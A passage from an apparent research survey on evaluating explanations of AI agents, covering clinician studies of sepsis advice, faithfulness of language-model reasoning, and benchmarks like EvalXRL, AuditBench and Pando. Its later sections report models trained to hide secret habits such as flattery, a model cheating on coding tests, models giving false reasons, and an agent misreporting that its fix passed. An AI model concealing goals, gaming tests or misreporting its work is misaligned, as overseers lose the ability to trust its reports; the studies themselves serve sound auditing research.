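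They then examined one fight in which the fighter attacked at steps 10 and 11 and made the special move at step 12. The scores for step 11 pointed to the input that wrongly marked the special move as unavailable. The input was wrong because the interface had not registered that the fighter was still on the ground after its first attack. Once the engineers corrected this, the fighters learned the expert sequence.

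This case shows that importance scores can lead engineers to a real bug. The successful repair is also better evidence for the diagnosis than a high rating from the engineers would be. But a single case can't show how often the scores help, and NetEase doesn't report how many other bugs its engineers investigated or how often the scores misled them.

The engineers may not have needed the scores. They already knew which step was wrong and which move they wanted, and might have found the false input by reading the values at step 11. To measure how much the scores help, a company could log every bug for several months and give engineers the scores for a randomly chosen half of the bugs.

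### Working alongside an agent

A teammate has to read an explanation while doing something else. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) studied this in Minecraft, where a person built a house while a computer-controlled partner gathered and crafted materials. In both experiments, each participant experienced three conditions in random order: a short phrase about what the partner was doing, decision trees for its policy with the current path highlighted, and no explanation.

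First, 48 people watched recorded games that paused every two minutes for questions. Both kinds of explanation helped them understand the partner's current decisions, but only the trees also helped them predict what it would do next.

The results differed when another 30 people built the house themselves. Novices finished faster with the short phrase than with no explanation, but the trees did not make them faster. Experts were slower with explanations than without. They were also slower when the display included the partner's predictions of what the expert would do than when it showed only how the partner chose its actions. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already had a good idea of what the partner would do, so reading the display took more time than it saved.

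The partner gave no advice, so comparing these conditions isolates the effect of the explanation. However, Paleja and colleagues split people into 17 experts and 13 novices only after noticing two clusters in how fast they built the house alone. The opposite effects in such small groups need confirmation from a study that defines the groups in advance. Paleja and colleagues also measured only the time to finish. Counting how often both partners went for the same material might have shown why the experts slowed down.

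People also rated the partner as more intelligent and a better teammate when they could see its trees, even though the trees didn't speed up either group.

Paleja and colleagues designed the partner's policy by hand, as trees with only four leaves each, so the display was completely faithful and about as small as a useful tree can be. A tree for a learned policy would probably be larger and sometimes wrong, so it might slow players down even more. But the researchers had also adjusted this partner to be highly cooperative. An explanation might be more valuable with a learned partner that sometimes does something harmful, which this study didn't test.

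### Doctors and a sepsis policy

In medicine, the agent usually recommends an action and a doctor decides. The best-studied example is the AI Clinician, a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening condition caused by infection. Researchers trained it with reinforcement learning on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients. It assigns each patient to one of 750 states and recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

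*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested recommendations with and without explanations. The study gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 patient cases each, the first four for practice. In some cases, the doctor saw only the patient's data. In others, the doctor also saw the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, the policy's recommendation, or the recommendation with an explanation. The table gives the average difference from the doses that doctors prescribed when they saw only the data.

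| Added information | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| Recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| Recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The explanation's effect is the difference between the last two rows, which is close to zero. Comparing only the first condition with the last would have attributed the recommendation's effect to the explanation. Even the recommendation's effect may be smaller than 90 ml, because these figures count a change in either direction as positive, so ordinary disagreement among doctors increases them. The 70 ml difference for other doctors' doses was not statistically significant.

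Part of the reason may be the type of explanation, which listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the average for the assigned state. A doctor can see from this why the policy assigned the patient to that state, but not why the recommended dose suits patients in that state. Some doctors commented that the listed measurements made no physiological sense. On average, the doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and their ratings were unrelated to how closely they followed the explained advice.

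Sepsis treatment has no agreed right answer, so Nagendran and colleagues could measure whether doctors changed their doses but not whether the new doses were better.

Explanations may still affect how doctors feel about a policy. Sivaraman, Bukowski and Levin (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, observed 24 intensive-care clinicians using sepsis recommendations on real patient cases. Explanations generally increased their confidence in the AI, but many followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another. A study that records only whether a doctor accepted or rejected a recommendation would miss this. If a doctor gives the recommended vasopressor but withholds the fluid, the study needs to score each dose separately.

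Research on readable clinical policies has relied more on clinicians' opinions. *Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük et al., 2021) describes INTERPOLE, which infers a policy from records of doctors' decisions, for example in diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. It models how a doctor's beliefs about a patient change and which actions those beliefs lead to. Clinicians assessed it by saying which descriptions of the decisions they preferred. Their preferences are relevant to whether doctors would use such a model, but they don't show that it would improve diagnosis.

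### When the advice is wrong

Over-reliance means following advice that one should have rejected, and under-reliance means rejecting good advice. A common way to measure how much advice affects a decision is to record it before and after the advice appears:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose)

If a doctor plans to give 200 ml per hour, sees a recommendation of 400 and settles on 300, the influence is 0.5. That is too much if 400 would harm the patient and perhaps too little if 400 is the best dose. Researchers can therefore use influence to detect over-reliance only when they know whether the advice is good.

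In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), the researchers controlled this by inventing both safe and unsafe recommendations. Nineteen doctors treated a mannequin in a simulated ward while wearing glasses that recorded where they looked. They looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (brief pauses of the eyes) compared with 704 when it was safe. But nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation averaged 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the study was too small to confirm or rule out a difference.

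Doctors' final vasopressor doses differed from unsafe advice by 0.30 micrograms per kg per minute and from safe advice by only 0.04. For fluid, the differences were similar, at 155 ml per hour for unsafe advice and 171 for safe advice. The fluid result might indicate over-reliance, but these figures don't show how far each doctor moved from the initial dose. A doctor may also look at an explanation without using it, or could reject a dangerous dose without reading the reasons.

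*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes another simulation, with six patient scenarios. Doctors changed at least one dose in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the AI's advice. Some failed to stop unsafe recommendations, and those who missed the largest number of them had started further from the average dose, but the link wasn't statistically significant.

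Earlier studies cited in Nagendran and colleagues' 2023 paper give more reason for concern, although most tested other kinds of AI. In one, only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong advice about a skin problem. In an experiment outside medicine, explanations made advice more influential, but poor explanations did so as much as good ones. An explanation can therefore persuade people without helping them judge the advice.

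We can check whether explanations improve people's judgement or only persuade them by subtracting the share of bad advice they follow from the share of good advice they follow. Suppose doctors follow 80% of good recommendations and 50% of bad ones, a gap of 30 points. If explanations raise these figures to 90% and 70%, the gap shrinks to 20 points. The doctors then trust the policy more but are worse at telling good advice from bad.

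To test whether explanations reduce over-reliance on a sepsis policy, a study needs both good and bad advice, each shown with and without an explanation. The 2023 study by Nagendran and colleagues showed advice with and without explanations but didn't classify the advice as good or bad. Their eye-tracking study used safe and unsafe advice but always showed its four explanations together, so neither study tested this.

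The largest of these experiments found that physicians can do much better than the advice they receive. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex cases of a kind the AI system handled badly. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions. They would have chosen it in only 31.8% if they had always followed the advice.

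Another group received advice that left more of the reasoning to them, and chose the best treatment in only 42.9% of decisions. Sivaraman and colleagues think that a definite recommendation, even a weak one, probably prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment. The result suggests that people don't always decide better when they get information instead of an answer. But all three groups received advice, so the experiment doesn't show how well the physicians would have done alone.

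Information and recommendations are also hard to separate completely. One display in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* summarised how often clinicians had taken each action in similar cases. The display did not recommend an action, but its designers acknowledge that users could read the most common one as a recommendation.

### Learning from the agent

Learners are tested after the help is gone, so over-reliance on it shows up as a poor score on the final test. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut and colleagues tried to teach people new chess concepts from AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. They looked for patterns in its internal calculations that were uncommon in human games and could be taught to another neural network.

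Four top grandmasters solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices in example positions, and then solved further puzzles without its help. All four improved, which suggests that even the best human players can learn from concepts that researchers extract from a policy.

The explanation here consisted mainly of well-chosen examples, each with the recommended move. The grandmasters may have benefited from seeing the examples grouped by concept, or simply from studying a stronger player's moves. To test this, a comparison group could study the same number of AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions and take the same final test. If that group improved just as much, the concepts would have added little.

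## How can explanations given in words be tested?

An explanation such as "The lander fired its main engine because it was falling too fast" is easy to read but hard to score. A computer can compare a decision tree with the network because the tree specifies an action in every state. The sentence about the lander doesn't define "too fast" or specify an action in any other state. Counting its words wouldn't help much, because a short sentence may be vague rather than simple. The explanation could also sound right but be false, for instance if the network had responded to altitude instead of speed. Language models can write fluent explanations like this for any action, whether or not they are true.

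Researchers have tested explanations given in words either by converting the text into rules that a computer can run or by checking whether a reader can use it to predict what the agent will do.

### Turning sentences into rules

Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, built a system that answers questions such as "when will you fire the main engine?" from recordings of an agent:

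1. A language model turns the question into a database query, which retrieves the recorded states in which the agent took that action.
2. The system replaces each number in these states with a level, such as "low" or "high".
3. It groups similar states, keeps the most common ones in each group, and notes every input that has the same level in all of them.
4. A template writes each group as a condition, such as "falling speed is high and tilt is low", and joins the conditions with "or".

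The language model only interprets the question. When the team asked three language models to write the explanation as well, the models left out some of the information and made errors in the rest.

To test the text, a program turns each condition back into a rule with a weight. Suppose 200 recorded lander states fit "falling speed is high and tilt is low", and the agent fired the main engine in 150 of them and did nothing in 50. If the condition appears in the text for both actions, it counts 0.75 towards the main engine and 0.25 towards doing nothing. In a new state, the program adds up the weights of the conditions that fit for each action and takes the action with the highest total. If none fits, it uses the nearest condition.

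Researchers can then score the rules like any surrogate policy, by action agreement and return. Terra and colleagues also count all the conditions, those that appear under more than one action, and the recorded states that no condition covers.

The rules did best in MountainCar. With five levels per input, they matched 91.6% of the agent's actions and got the car up the hill in some episodes. With two levels, the CartPole rules matched about 74% of actions but earned about 15% of the top score, and the Lunar Lander rules matched 49% and had a negative return. Terra and colleagues blame the low scores on wrong actions in a few critical states.

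The industrial case is a simulated phone network with seven base stations, where agents tilt the antennas up or down by one degree or leave them alone. Autonomous Policy Explanation, in the first row, is an older method that uses only two levels.

| Policy | Conditions in the text | Same action as the agent | Reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Policy Explanation | 17.0 | 72.0% | 10.54 |
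| New method, two levels | 16.8 | 70.4% | 10.88 |
| New method, six levels | 21.4 | 78.9% | 9.94 |
| New method, six levels, thresholds tuned for fidelity | 20.0 | 80.2% | 10.10 |
| The original agent | – | 100% | 11.08 |

Rules produced from the text that best describes the agent earn less than rules produced from the cruder text, so here too a more accurate description does not make a better replacement for the agent.

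### What the conversion loses and adds

The text uses words like "high" where the rules use numbers, and a reader may assume a different number from the one in the rule. Terra and colleagues describe an expert who calls a signal-to-noise ratio high above 13 decibels, although a threshold of 10 separates the recorded actions more cleanly. Moving the threshold to 10 may raise the fidelity score, but the expert will then misread the explanation.

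The system can also leave out rare states, which improved the score even though some of those states may be vital, as with pruned trees. Averaged over all four tasks, the rules matched 67.4% of actions when the system kept only the most common 70% of states in each group, and 63.1% when it kept all of them.

The converted rules may also predict the agent better than a person reading the text would. If the same condition appears under "fire the main engine" and "do nothing", the program uses its weights to choose between them. If no condition fits, it calculates which is nearest. Few people would do either in their heads. Terra and colleagues also scored the rules on the same recordings they had used to write the text, so the agreement figures may be too high for new situations.

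The method depends on the template, because a program can reverse a template exactly. It couldn't do this with a free sentence such as "the craft seemed unstable", because somebody would have to interpret the sentence first.

### Text written from a decision tree

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied free-text explanations in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*. They used DAgger to train a decision tree to imitate an agent. To explain an action, they gave a language model the tests on the tree's path to that action, and the model wrote a short explanation.

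The main task was a simulated search and rescue in a grid of 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues victims. The trees matched between 83% and 100% of the agents' actions in this task, 78% in Pacman and 75% in BabyAI, a small navigation task. The system gives an explanation only when the tree's action matches the agent's. This prevents some errors, but it leaves about a quarter of the BabyAI actions unexplained, and the tree can still pick the same action as the agent for a different reason.

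Zhang and colleagues wrote the agents' strategies by hand, so they knew the true reasons for each move. Some agents explored every room before clearing any rubble. An expert checked 20 of GPT-4's explanations of these agents, all for states where exploring and rescuing would lead to the same move. When given the path through the decision tree, GPT-4 named the right strategy in 18 of them. When given recorded examples of the agent's moves instead, it never did, because it explained the moves as attempts to rescue people as soon as possible. Even with the path, it named the right room as the agent's destination in only 7 of the 20.

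The team then showed 29 people, mostly university students, animations of the agents. The participants predicted the next move, read an explanation and predicted again. They did significantly better with the path-based text than with no explanation, text based on recorded moves, or a plain printout of the path. Their odds of being right were between 4 and 18 times as high, although the paper's main text and appendix assign the three ratios to different comparisons. Their results with the path-based text did not differ significantly from those with a human expert's explanations, but this test depended on only 16 cases in which the two led to different results, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

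Participants' opinions were much less informative. The path-based text helped them far more than the text based on recorded moves, but they showed no significant preference for it. In interviews, some said an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but they liked it anyway, because it could have been true of another agent. Participants also couldn't detect *hallucinations*, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. The passages they marked as wrong had no significant connection to the passages that were actually wrong. Asking readers whether a text is accurate is therefore a poor test of its accuracy.

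Prediction tests can also be misleading. GPT-4 used recorded examples to predict more than half of the next moves of an agent that followed a fixed route, but it never identified why the agent made them.

### Agents that give their own reasons

Some agents are language models that write out their reasoning before each action. Researchers have no separate tree or network containing the true reason to compare this reasoning with, so they change the situation and check whether the stated reason still predicts what the model does. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) called this *counterfactual simulatability*. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers that dolphins swim "because all aquatic animals swim". A reader would expect the model to answer that starfish swim too, and if it doesn't, the explanation has misled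 the reader.

A good guesser might predict the model without any explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), language models acting as readers scored above 0.7 on several datasets before they had seen a single explanation or example. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure the improvement as a share of the room for improvement:

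normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If readers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 6 points out of a possible 20, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two heart patients who differed in at most two details. Five language models, some of them among the 18, acted as readers. The normalized gain was between 11% and 37%, and models' own explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer. However, 5–15% of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women and explained that it followed a principle of not intervening, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

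A language model can give different answers to the same question, so *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run can't settle whether an explanation is faithful. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) address this by running each version of a prompt 30 times. In one case, Gemma gave the wrong range for a function in some code in 26 of 30 runs. The suspected cause was that the code named two numbers "max" and "min". With neutral names, the error appeared in 1 of 30 runs, which is strong evidence for that explanation.

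### Reasons over many steps

Most of these tests concern single answers. An agent also has to update its reasons as the situation changes, and two experiments from October 2026 examine this most closely.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, archive unlocked files without touching locked ones in episodes of up to eight turns. Some messages reported that a file's lock had changed but not whether the file was now locked or unlocked, so the agent had to work this out from the history. When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning, about 2% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, compared with 23% when it didn't.

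The researchers then took pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. Neither model moved the locked file when it kept its original reasoning. When given the reasoning written for the history where the file was unlocked, Qwen3-8B moved it in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. Changing the history but not the reasoning made a difference in at most two pairs.

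This is good evidence that the written reasoning affects the action, but weaker evidence that the stated reason does. When Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the sentences about the lock, the action changed in just one pair. The models seem to follow the plan in the text more than the fact given to justify it. When a lock had changed during the episode, swapping the reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B.

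Reasons can also go out of date. In 75 cases, a file that Qwen3-8B had correctly noted as unlocked was then locked. The model still moved the file in 31 cases when it kept its notes but didn't reason again, and in 21 when it reasoned again. So someone who reads an agent's reasons at step three may predict its action at step seven badly, even if the reasons were accurate when written.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in a small maze with a key and a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points in 1,276 decisions and made it choose at once. Its choice typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the model announced a choice in its text, the choice had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words).

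The later text still had some influence on the action. Adding one sentence in favour of the second-best move nearly always changed the choice when the model was undecided, and did so in 62.5% of cases even when its confidence was at least 95%. But the model's account of the maze explained little about its moves. Okcu and colleagues repeatedly asked it six questions about its current state, and when its preferred move changed, the correctness of its answers changed in only 14 of 682 cases. In three examples, it correctly reported a wall and then walked into it.

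Neither team tested whether readers predict the agent's later actions better when given its reasons, so we don't know whether the gains Mayne and colleagues found for single answers hold over a whole episode.

A simpler test is to check whether the agent's words match its actions. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) describes a program-repair agent that reported its fix had passed every test, then reported one step later that the bug was still there. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), the driving models that best predicted a car's path were among the most likely to give reasons that didn't fit the path they chose. Such checks catch contradictions, but they can't show that a consistent explanation gives the agent's real reasons.

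### Which measures carry over

| Measure | Text about a conventional policy | A language-model agent's own reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Action agreement | Works once the text becomes rules | Works if a reader predicts the actions, but needs repeated runs |
| Weighted agreement | Works if the policy has Q-values | Researchers must decide which errors matter, such as moving a locked file |
| Return | Works for the rules | Can't separate the explanation from the agent |
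| Compactness | Number of conditions | Number of words, a weak guide to difficulty |
| Counterfactual validity | Change the state and run the policy | Change the prompt or the environment and run the agent many times |
| Prediction against a no-explanation baseline | Works | Works |

Of the measures, return transfers worst to explanations given in words. A text about the lander's network has no effect on its return, but deleting a language-model agent's reasoning produces a different and often worse agent, as the rise in broken rules from 2% to 23% shows. That rise measures how much the reasoning helps the agent act, but reasoning that misleads people about why the agent acted could help it just as much.

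## Can planted faults and automated users replace human studies?

A learned policy doesn't come with a known correct explanation, but researchers can set up an agent so that they know the right answer in advance. They can write the agent's decision rule themselves, train the agent on a reward they have chosen, or insert a bug. The Ms. Pac-Man study of goal identification used chosen rewards, and the Space Invaders study of an agent that couldn't see its own ship used an inserted bug.

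Once a program can score the answers, a language model can also replace the human participant. Rachum and colleagues expect this to be orders of magnitude cheaper and faster than recruiting people. It is less clear whether a study with a model measures the same thing as a study with people.

### Simulated doctors and birds in the sky

Suppose a method analyzes thousands of medical records and outputs a small decision tree as the rule the doctors were following. This result is plausible because medical guidelines often take the form of trees, but the method might produce a small tree from any set of records. Chan, Bica and colleagues (2021), in *The Medkit-Learn(ing) Environment*, point out that real records aren't enough to check the tree because nobody knows the rule behind the doctors' decisions.

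Their software generates artificial records for a general hospital ward and intensive care, using a rule that the researcher knows. One model, trained on real records, simulates how the patients' condition changes, and a separate policy chooses the treatments. A researcher can therefore change the treatment policy, for example to a decision tree, and keep the same patient model.

The simulated doctor is adjustable too. Researchers can set how much of a patient's history the doctor considers, hide some measurements, or mix the policies of several doctors. They can also vary how consistent the doctor is:

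probability of a treatment ∝ exp(β · score of the treatment)

At β = 0 the doctor picks at random. If there are only two treatments and one scores a point higher, the doctor chooses it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5.

When Chan and colleagues made the simulated doctors less consistent, behaviour cloning went from slightly the worst of four imitation methods to the best on average. A real dataset contains only one level of consistency, so it would have produced only one of these rankings. The software has no built-in rewards, so researchers can use it to test whether a method recovers the doctor's policy, but not whether patients would do better under another one.

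The best-known work with inserted bugs concerns image classifiers. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, sorted bugs by whether they come from the training data, the model or the images it is given after training. To create a data bug, they put every bird in the training set against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The classifier then labelled empty skies as birds and empty bamboo forests as dogs 97% of the time, so it had learned the backgrounds.

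Saliency maps revealed that the model relied on the background. The researchers compared each map with the one the same method produced for the background alone, and the similarity was between 0.78 and 0.98 out of 1, while a random map scored almost 0. The maps were much less useful for another bug, in which 10% of the training images had the wrong label, because a mislabelled image produced nearly the same map as it did when the label was correct.

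Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers, and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each one. With two of the three kinds of map, the median rating was 4 for a sound classifier and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With the third, Integrated Gradients, the median was 3 for both classifiers. People rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. Some people still recommended the classifier that relied on backgrounds, even though the maps had shown that bug clearly.

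### EvalXRL: a coding agent makes the repair

EvalXRL, the benchmark that Rachum and colleagues are planning, also requires a repair. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) proposed a similar benchmark for classifiers, in which people use explanations to suggest improvements and the score is the gain in test performance.

In EvalXRL, a language model called the "coder" debugs a broken agent. It receives the agent, its source code and weights, and one explanation method with its papers, documentation and tools. It works in a sealed environment with no internet access. The coder can run the explanation method, propose a cause for the fault, and run the method again with different settings to check that cause. It can also change the code and retrain the agent. A separate program that the coder can't alter then measures how well the repaired agent performs.

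The three main environments are:

- *Treasure Grid*, a 6 × 6 grid with large treasures worth 10 points, small ones worth 1 and pits that cost 5.
- *Datacenter Cooling*, in which the agent controls cooling units and has to balance energy costs, safe temperatures and wear on the equipment.
- *Traffic Light Control*, in which the agent sets the signals at several junctions.

| Environment | Inserted fault | Result |
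|---|---|---|
| Treasure Grid | Discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99 | The agent settles for small treasures nearby |
| Treasure Grid | Rewards clipped during training | Large and small treasures look equally good |
| Datacenter Cooling | A temperature sensor reads 5°C too high | The agent reacts to heat that isn't there |
| Datacenter Cooling | Training on summer weather, use in winter | The agent meets conditions it never learned to handle |
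| Traffic Light Control | A reward that favours rapid signal changes | More cars pass each second, but queues grow |
| Traffic Light Control | Training on quiet roads, use at rush hour | The agent meets traffic it never learned to handle |

A small change in the code, such as a different discount factor, can alter behaviour. At a discount factor of 0.3, a 10-point treasure is worth less than a 1-point treasure two steps closer, because 10 × 0.3² is only 0.9. At 0.99, it would still be worth 9.8.

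The repair score is the share of the lost performance that the coder recovers:

score = (repaired − broken) / (healthy − broken)

with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1. Suppose a healthy lander earns 250 points and a broken one 50. A coder who uses reward bars brings it back to 200, for a score of 0.75. If a coder without any explanation reaches 170, or 0.60, the reward bars get credit for 0.15.

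The coder without an explanation is one of two controls. The other, which Rachum and colleagues call the "cheat oracle", is a coder given a plain description of the fault. It shows roughly how much a perfect diagnosis would help. Each combination of fault and method will run at least six times, because results in reinforcement learning vary so much between runs. The first round will cover three or four methods, starting with reward decomposition, counterfactuals and written explanations of actions. Saliency maps, VIPER's trees, programs and HIGHLIGHTS clips may follow.

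Rachum and colleagues have three hypotheses. They expect different methods to help with different faults, in which case no single ranking of methods would make sense. They expect the oracle to score highly but not perfectly, since a coder may understand a fault and still fail to fix it. And they expect at least one method to make the coder score lower on some fault than it would with no explanation. This could happen if a method reports a true symptom that has nothing to do with the cause.

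The no-explanation baseline is the best feature of the design, but it could make some of the faults useless for comparing methods. A coder who reads the training code may notice a discount factor of 0.3 immediately, or retrain the agent with standard settings without finding the fault. If the baseline score is 0.95, no method can add more than 0.05. The changes in weather and traffic may be better tests because the code contains no error to notice.

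A team could also raise its method's score without changing the method, by rewriting the instructions and examples given to the coder. Rachum and colleagues plan to publish these materials, and suggest comparing a rich and a minimal version of them for each method. They also worry that the coder may recognise standard bugs from its training data, and would test this by asking it to name a fault from a description alone.

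They published the design in August 2026 and described a pilot as the immediate next step. No results had appeared by early December.

### Would a person have been helped too?

An explanation that helps a language model fix an agent may not help a person. Rachum and colleagues accept this, but argue that coding agents increasingly do the work of engineers who debug models, so it is worth knowing what helps these coding agents anyway. They also think the test can rule out methods, because a language model is a fairly literal reader and an explanation that fails to help it is unlikely to help a person.

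The best evidence on this last point comes from *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 predicted how likely two smaller language models were to answer "yes" to unusual questions about topics such as hiring and moral dilemmas. GPT-4 saw ten similar questions with the model's answers, either alone or with explanations. The explanations were counterfactuals, the model's own reasons, or lists of the words that mattered most, which came in two kinds.

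None of the explanation methods reliably reduced GPT-4's prediction error, for which 0 is perfect. Without explanations, the error averaged 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. With explanations, it was between 0.09 and 0.10 for the first model and between 0.08 and 0.10 for the second.

GPT-4 might have been bad at using explanations, so Mills and colleagues tested it on a simple formula whose workings they knew. A vague description of the formula cut the error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights cut it to 0.16. GPT-4 could therefore use a good explanation, at least for a formula this simple. Any benchmark with an automated user should include a check like this, as EvalXRL does with its cheat oracle.

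Ten people then made the same predictions for a sample of the questions. Overall, the explanations didn't clearly help them either. But on the hiring questions, people did better with the models' own reasons and with the lists of important words, while GPT-4 did just as well without them. GPT-4 also predicted better than people on almost every topic, which left less room for explanations to help. Mills and colleagues conclude that their benchmark is more likely to miss a useful explanation than to reward a useless one. Rachum and colleagues assume the opposite, but the conclusion by Mills and colleagues rests on a few comparisons that could be due to chance.

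The risk is probably greatest for visual explanations. Videos did best with people in the Ms. Pac-Man study, but a coding agent that works by typing commands may get very little from them.

Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) had more encouraging results in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, which repeated a published experiment with seven language models in place of the participants. The original participants saw an app's verdict on whether someone was over the drink-driving limit, or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe, along with a causal or counterfactual explanation. They rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted further verdicts and said how confident they felt.

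The two best language models reproduced six of the nine statistical conclusions. They matched the human results on every conclusion about predictions and did worst on confidence. This supports using language models in benchmarks that score what users do with an explanation, but not using them to answer questionnaires. However, this is one experiment on two similar kinds of explanation, and the models may have been trained on the published results.

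That last possibility matters because *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) found that models answered differently from people on a less familiar task. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. People typically choose 17, because they expect others to undercut 20 and then undercut one another. Nearly all of the eight models mostly chose 19 or 20, and every model's pattern of answers differed from that of the 108 people in the original study. The models' answers also shifted when the researchers changed the language of the prompt or told the model to act as a human player.

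Earlier studies found that language models reason about as deeply as people, or more deeply, in better-known games of the same kind. Gao and colleagues found that the models could recite the instructions for those games but not for this one, which suggests that memory explains part of the earlier success. The models they tested date from early 2024 and are far weaker than today's, but the result may still hold, since the larger models in the study were not consistently more human-like than the smaller ones. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users of an AI agent with real users in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and concluded that the simulated users were unreliable stand-ins.

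A benchmark only needs simulated users to rank explanation methods in the same order as people do, even if they don't behave exactly like people. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) makes this point and works out when the order stays the same. Suppose people predict the lander's actions correctly 70% of the time with a tree and 60% of the time with video clips. A language model that scores 20 points higher than people with both still ranks the tree first. One that scores 15 points higher with the clips alone reverses the order. The order can reverse only if the model's error differs between methods by more than people's scores do. The paper measures how well rankings from 14 models match those from five human studies of explanations. Such comparisons are much more relevant to EvalXRL than Gao's game is, but none of them yet involves repairing an agent.

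Rachum and colleagues plan to interview about 12 people with software experience and check whether they agree with the coder about each method. Until then, they call EvalXRL "a filter, not a substitute". That seems right, as long as nobody rejects a method meant for people just because it fails the filter.

### Informative tools that don't help the investigator

A tool that produces accurate information may not help even automated users. Two 2026 benchmarks, AuditBench and Pando, show this using language models with a planted secret rather than game-playing or robot policies.

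For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 secret habits, such as flattering users or quietly favouring one country's interests. They also trained the models not to admit the habit. An investigator, itself a language model, could chat with each model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses about the habit. The table gives the share of runs in which one of the guesses was right.

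| Extra tool | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text outside a chat, with a helper that writes many prompts | 58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's internal activity that should make it more honest | 22.3% |

Without the helper, the text-continuation tool barely helped. The investigator never used it in two thirds of the runs where it was available. This is a problem for any benchmark of explanation methods, because a low score may mean that the investigator didn't use the method or used it badly.

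Some tools did harm by drawing the investigator's attention away from better evidence. The "honest" models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Rachum and colleagues cite this result to support their prediction that some explanation methods will make repairs worse.

The investigator also failed to draw the right conclusion from accurate information. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. A tool that labels patterns in a model's internal activity correctly pointed to programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A researcher who scored only the tool would have counted its output as a success.

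In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted something closer to a policy. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following a decision tree that uses one to four of ten inputs. Some models also learned to give the true reason for each decision, and others learned to give a false reason that named the wrong inputs. An automated investigator saw ten decisions and had to predict the rest.

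| Extra information | Model gives no reason | Model gives the true reason | Model gives a false reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4% | **81.8%** | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | **79.7%** | 79.4% | **78.7%** |
| Four other tools that read the model's internals | 73.3–74.9% | 70.7–73.5% | 74.9–75.5% |

When the models were honest, asking them for their reasons worked better than any tool. Otherwise the best tool was relevance patching, which traces the output back to each input. The other four tools ranged from 2.3 points worse than no tool to half a point better. Zhong and colleagues found that these tools mainly responded to which inputs were present, whether or not the decision depended on them.

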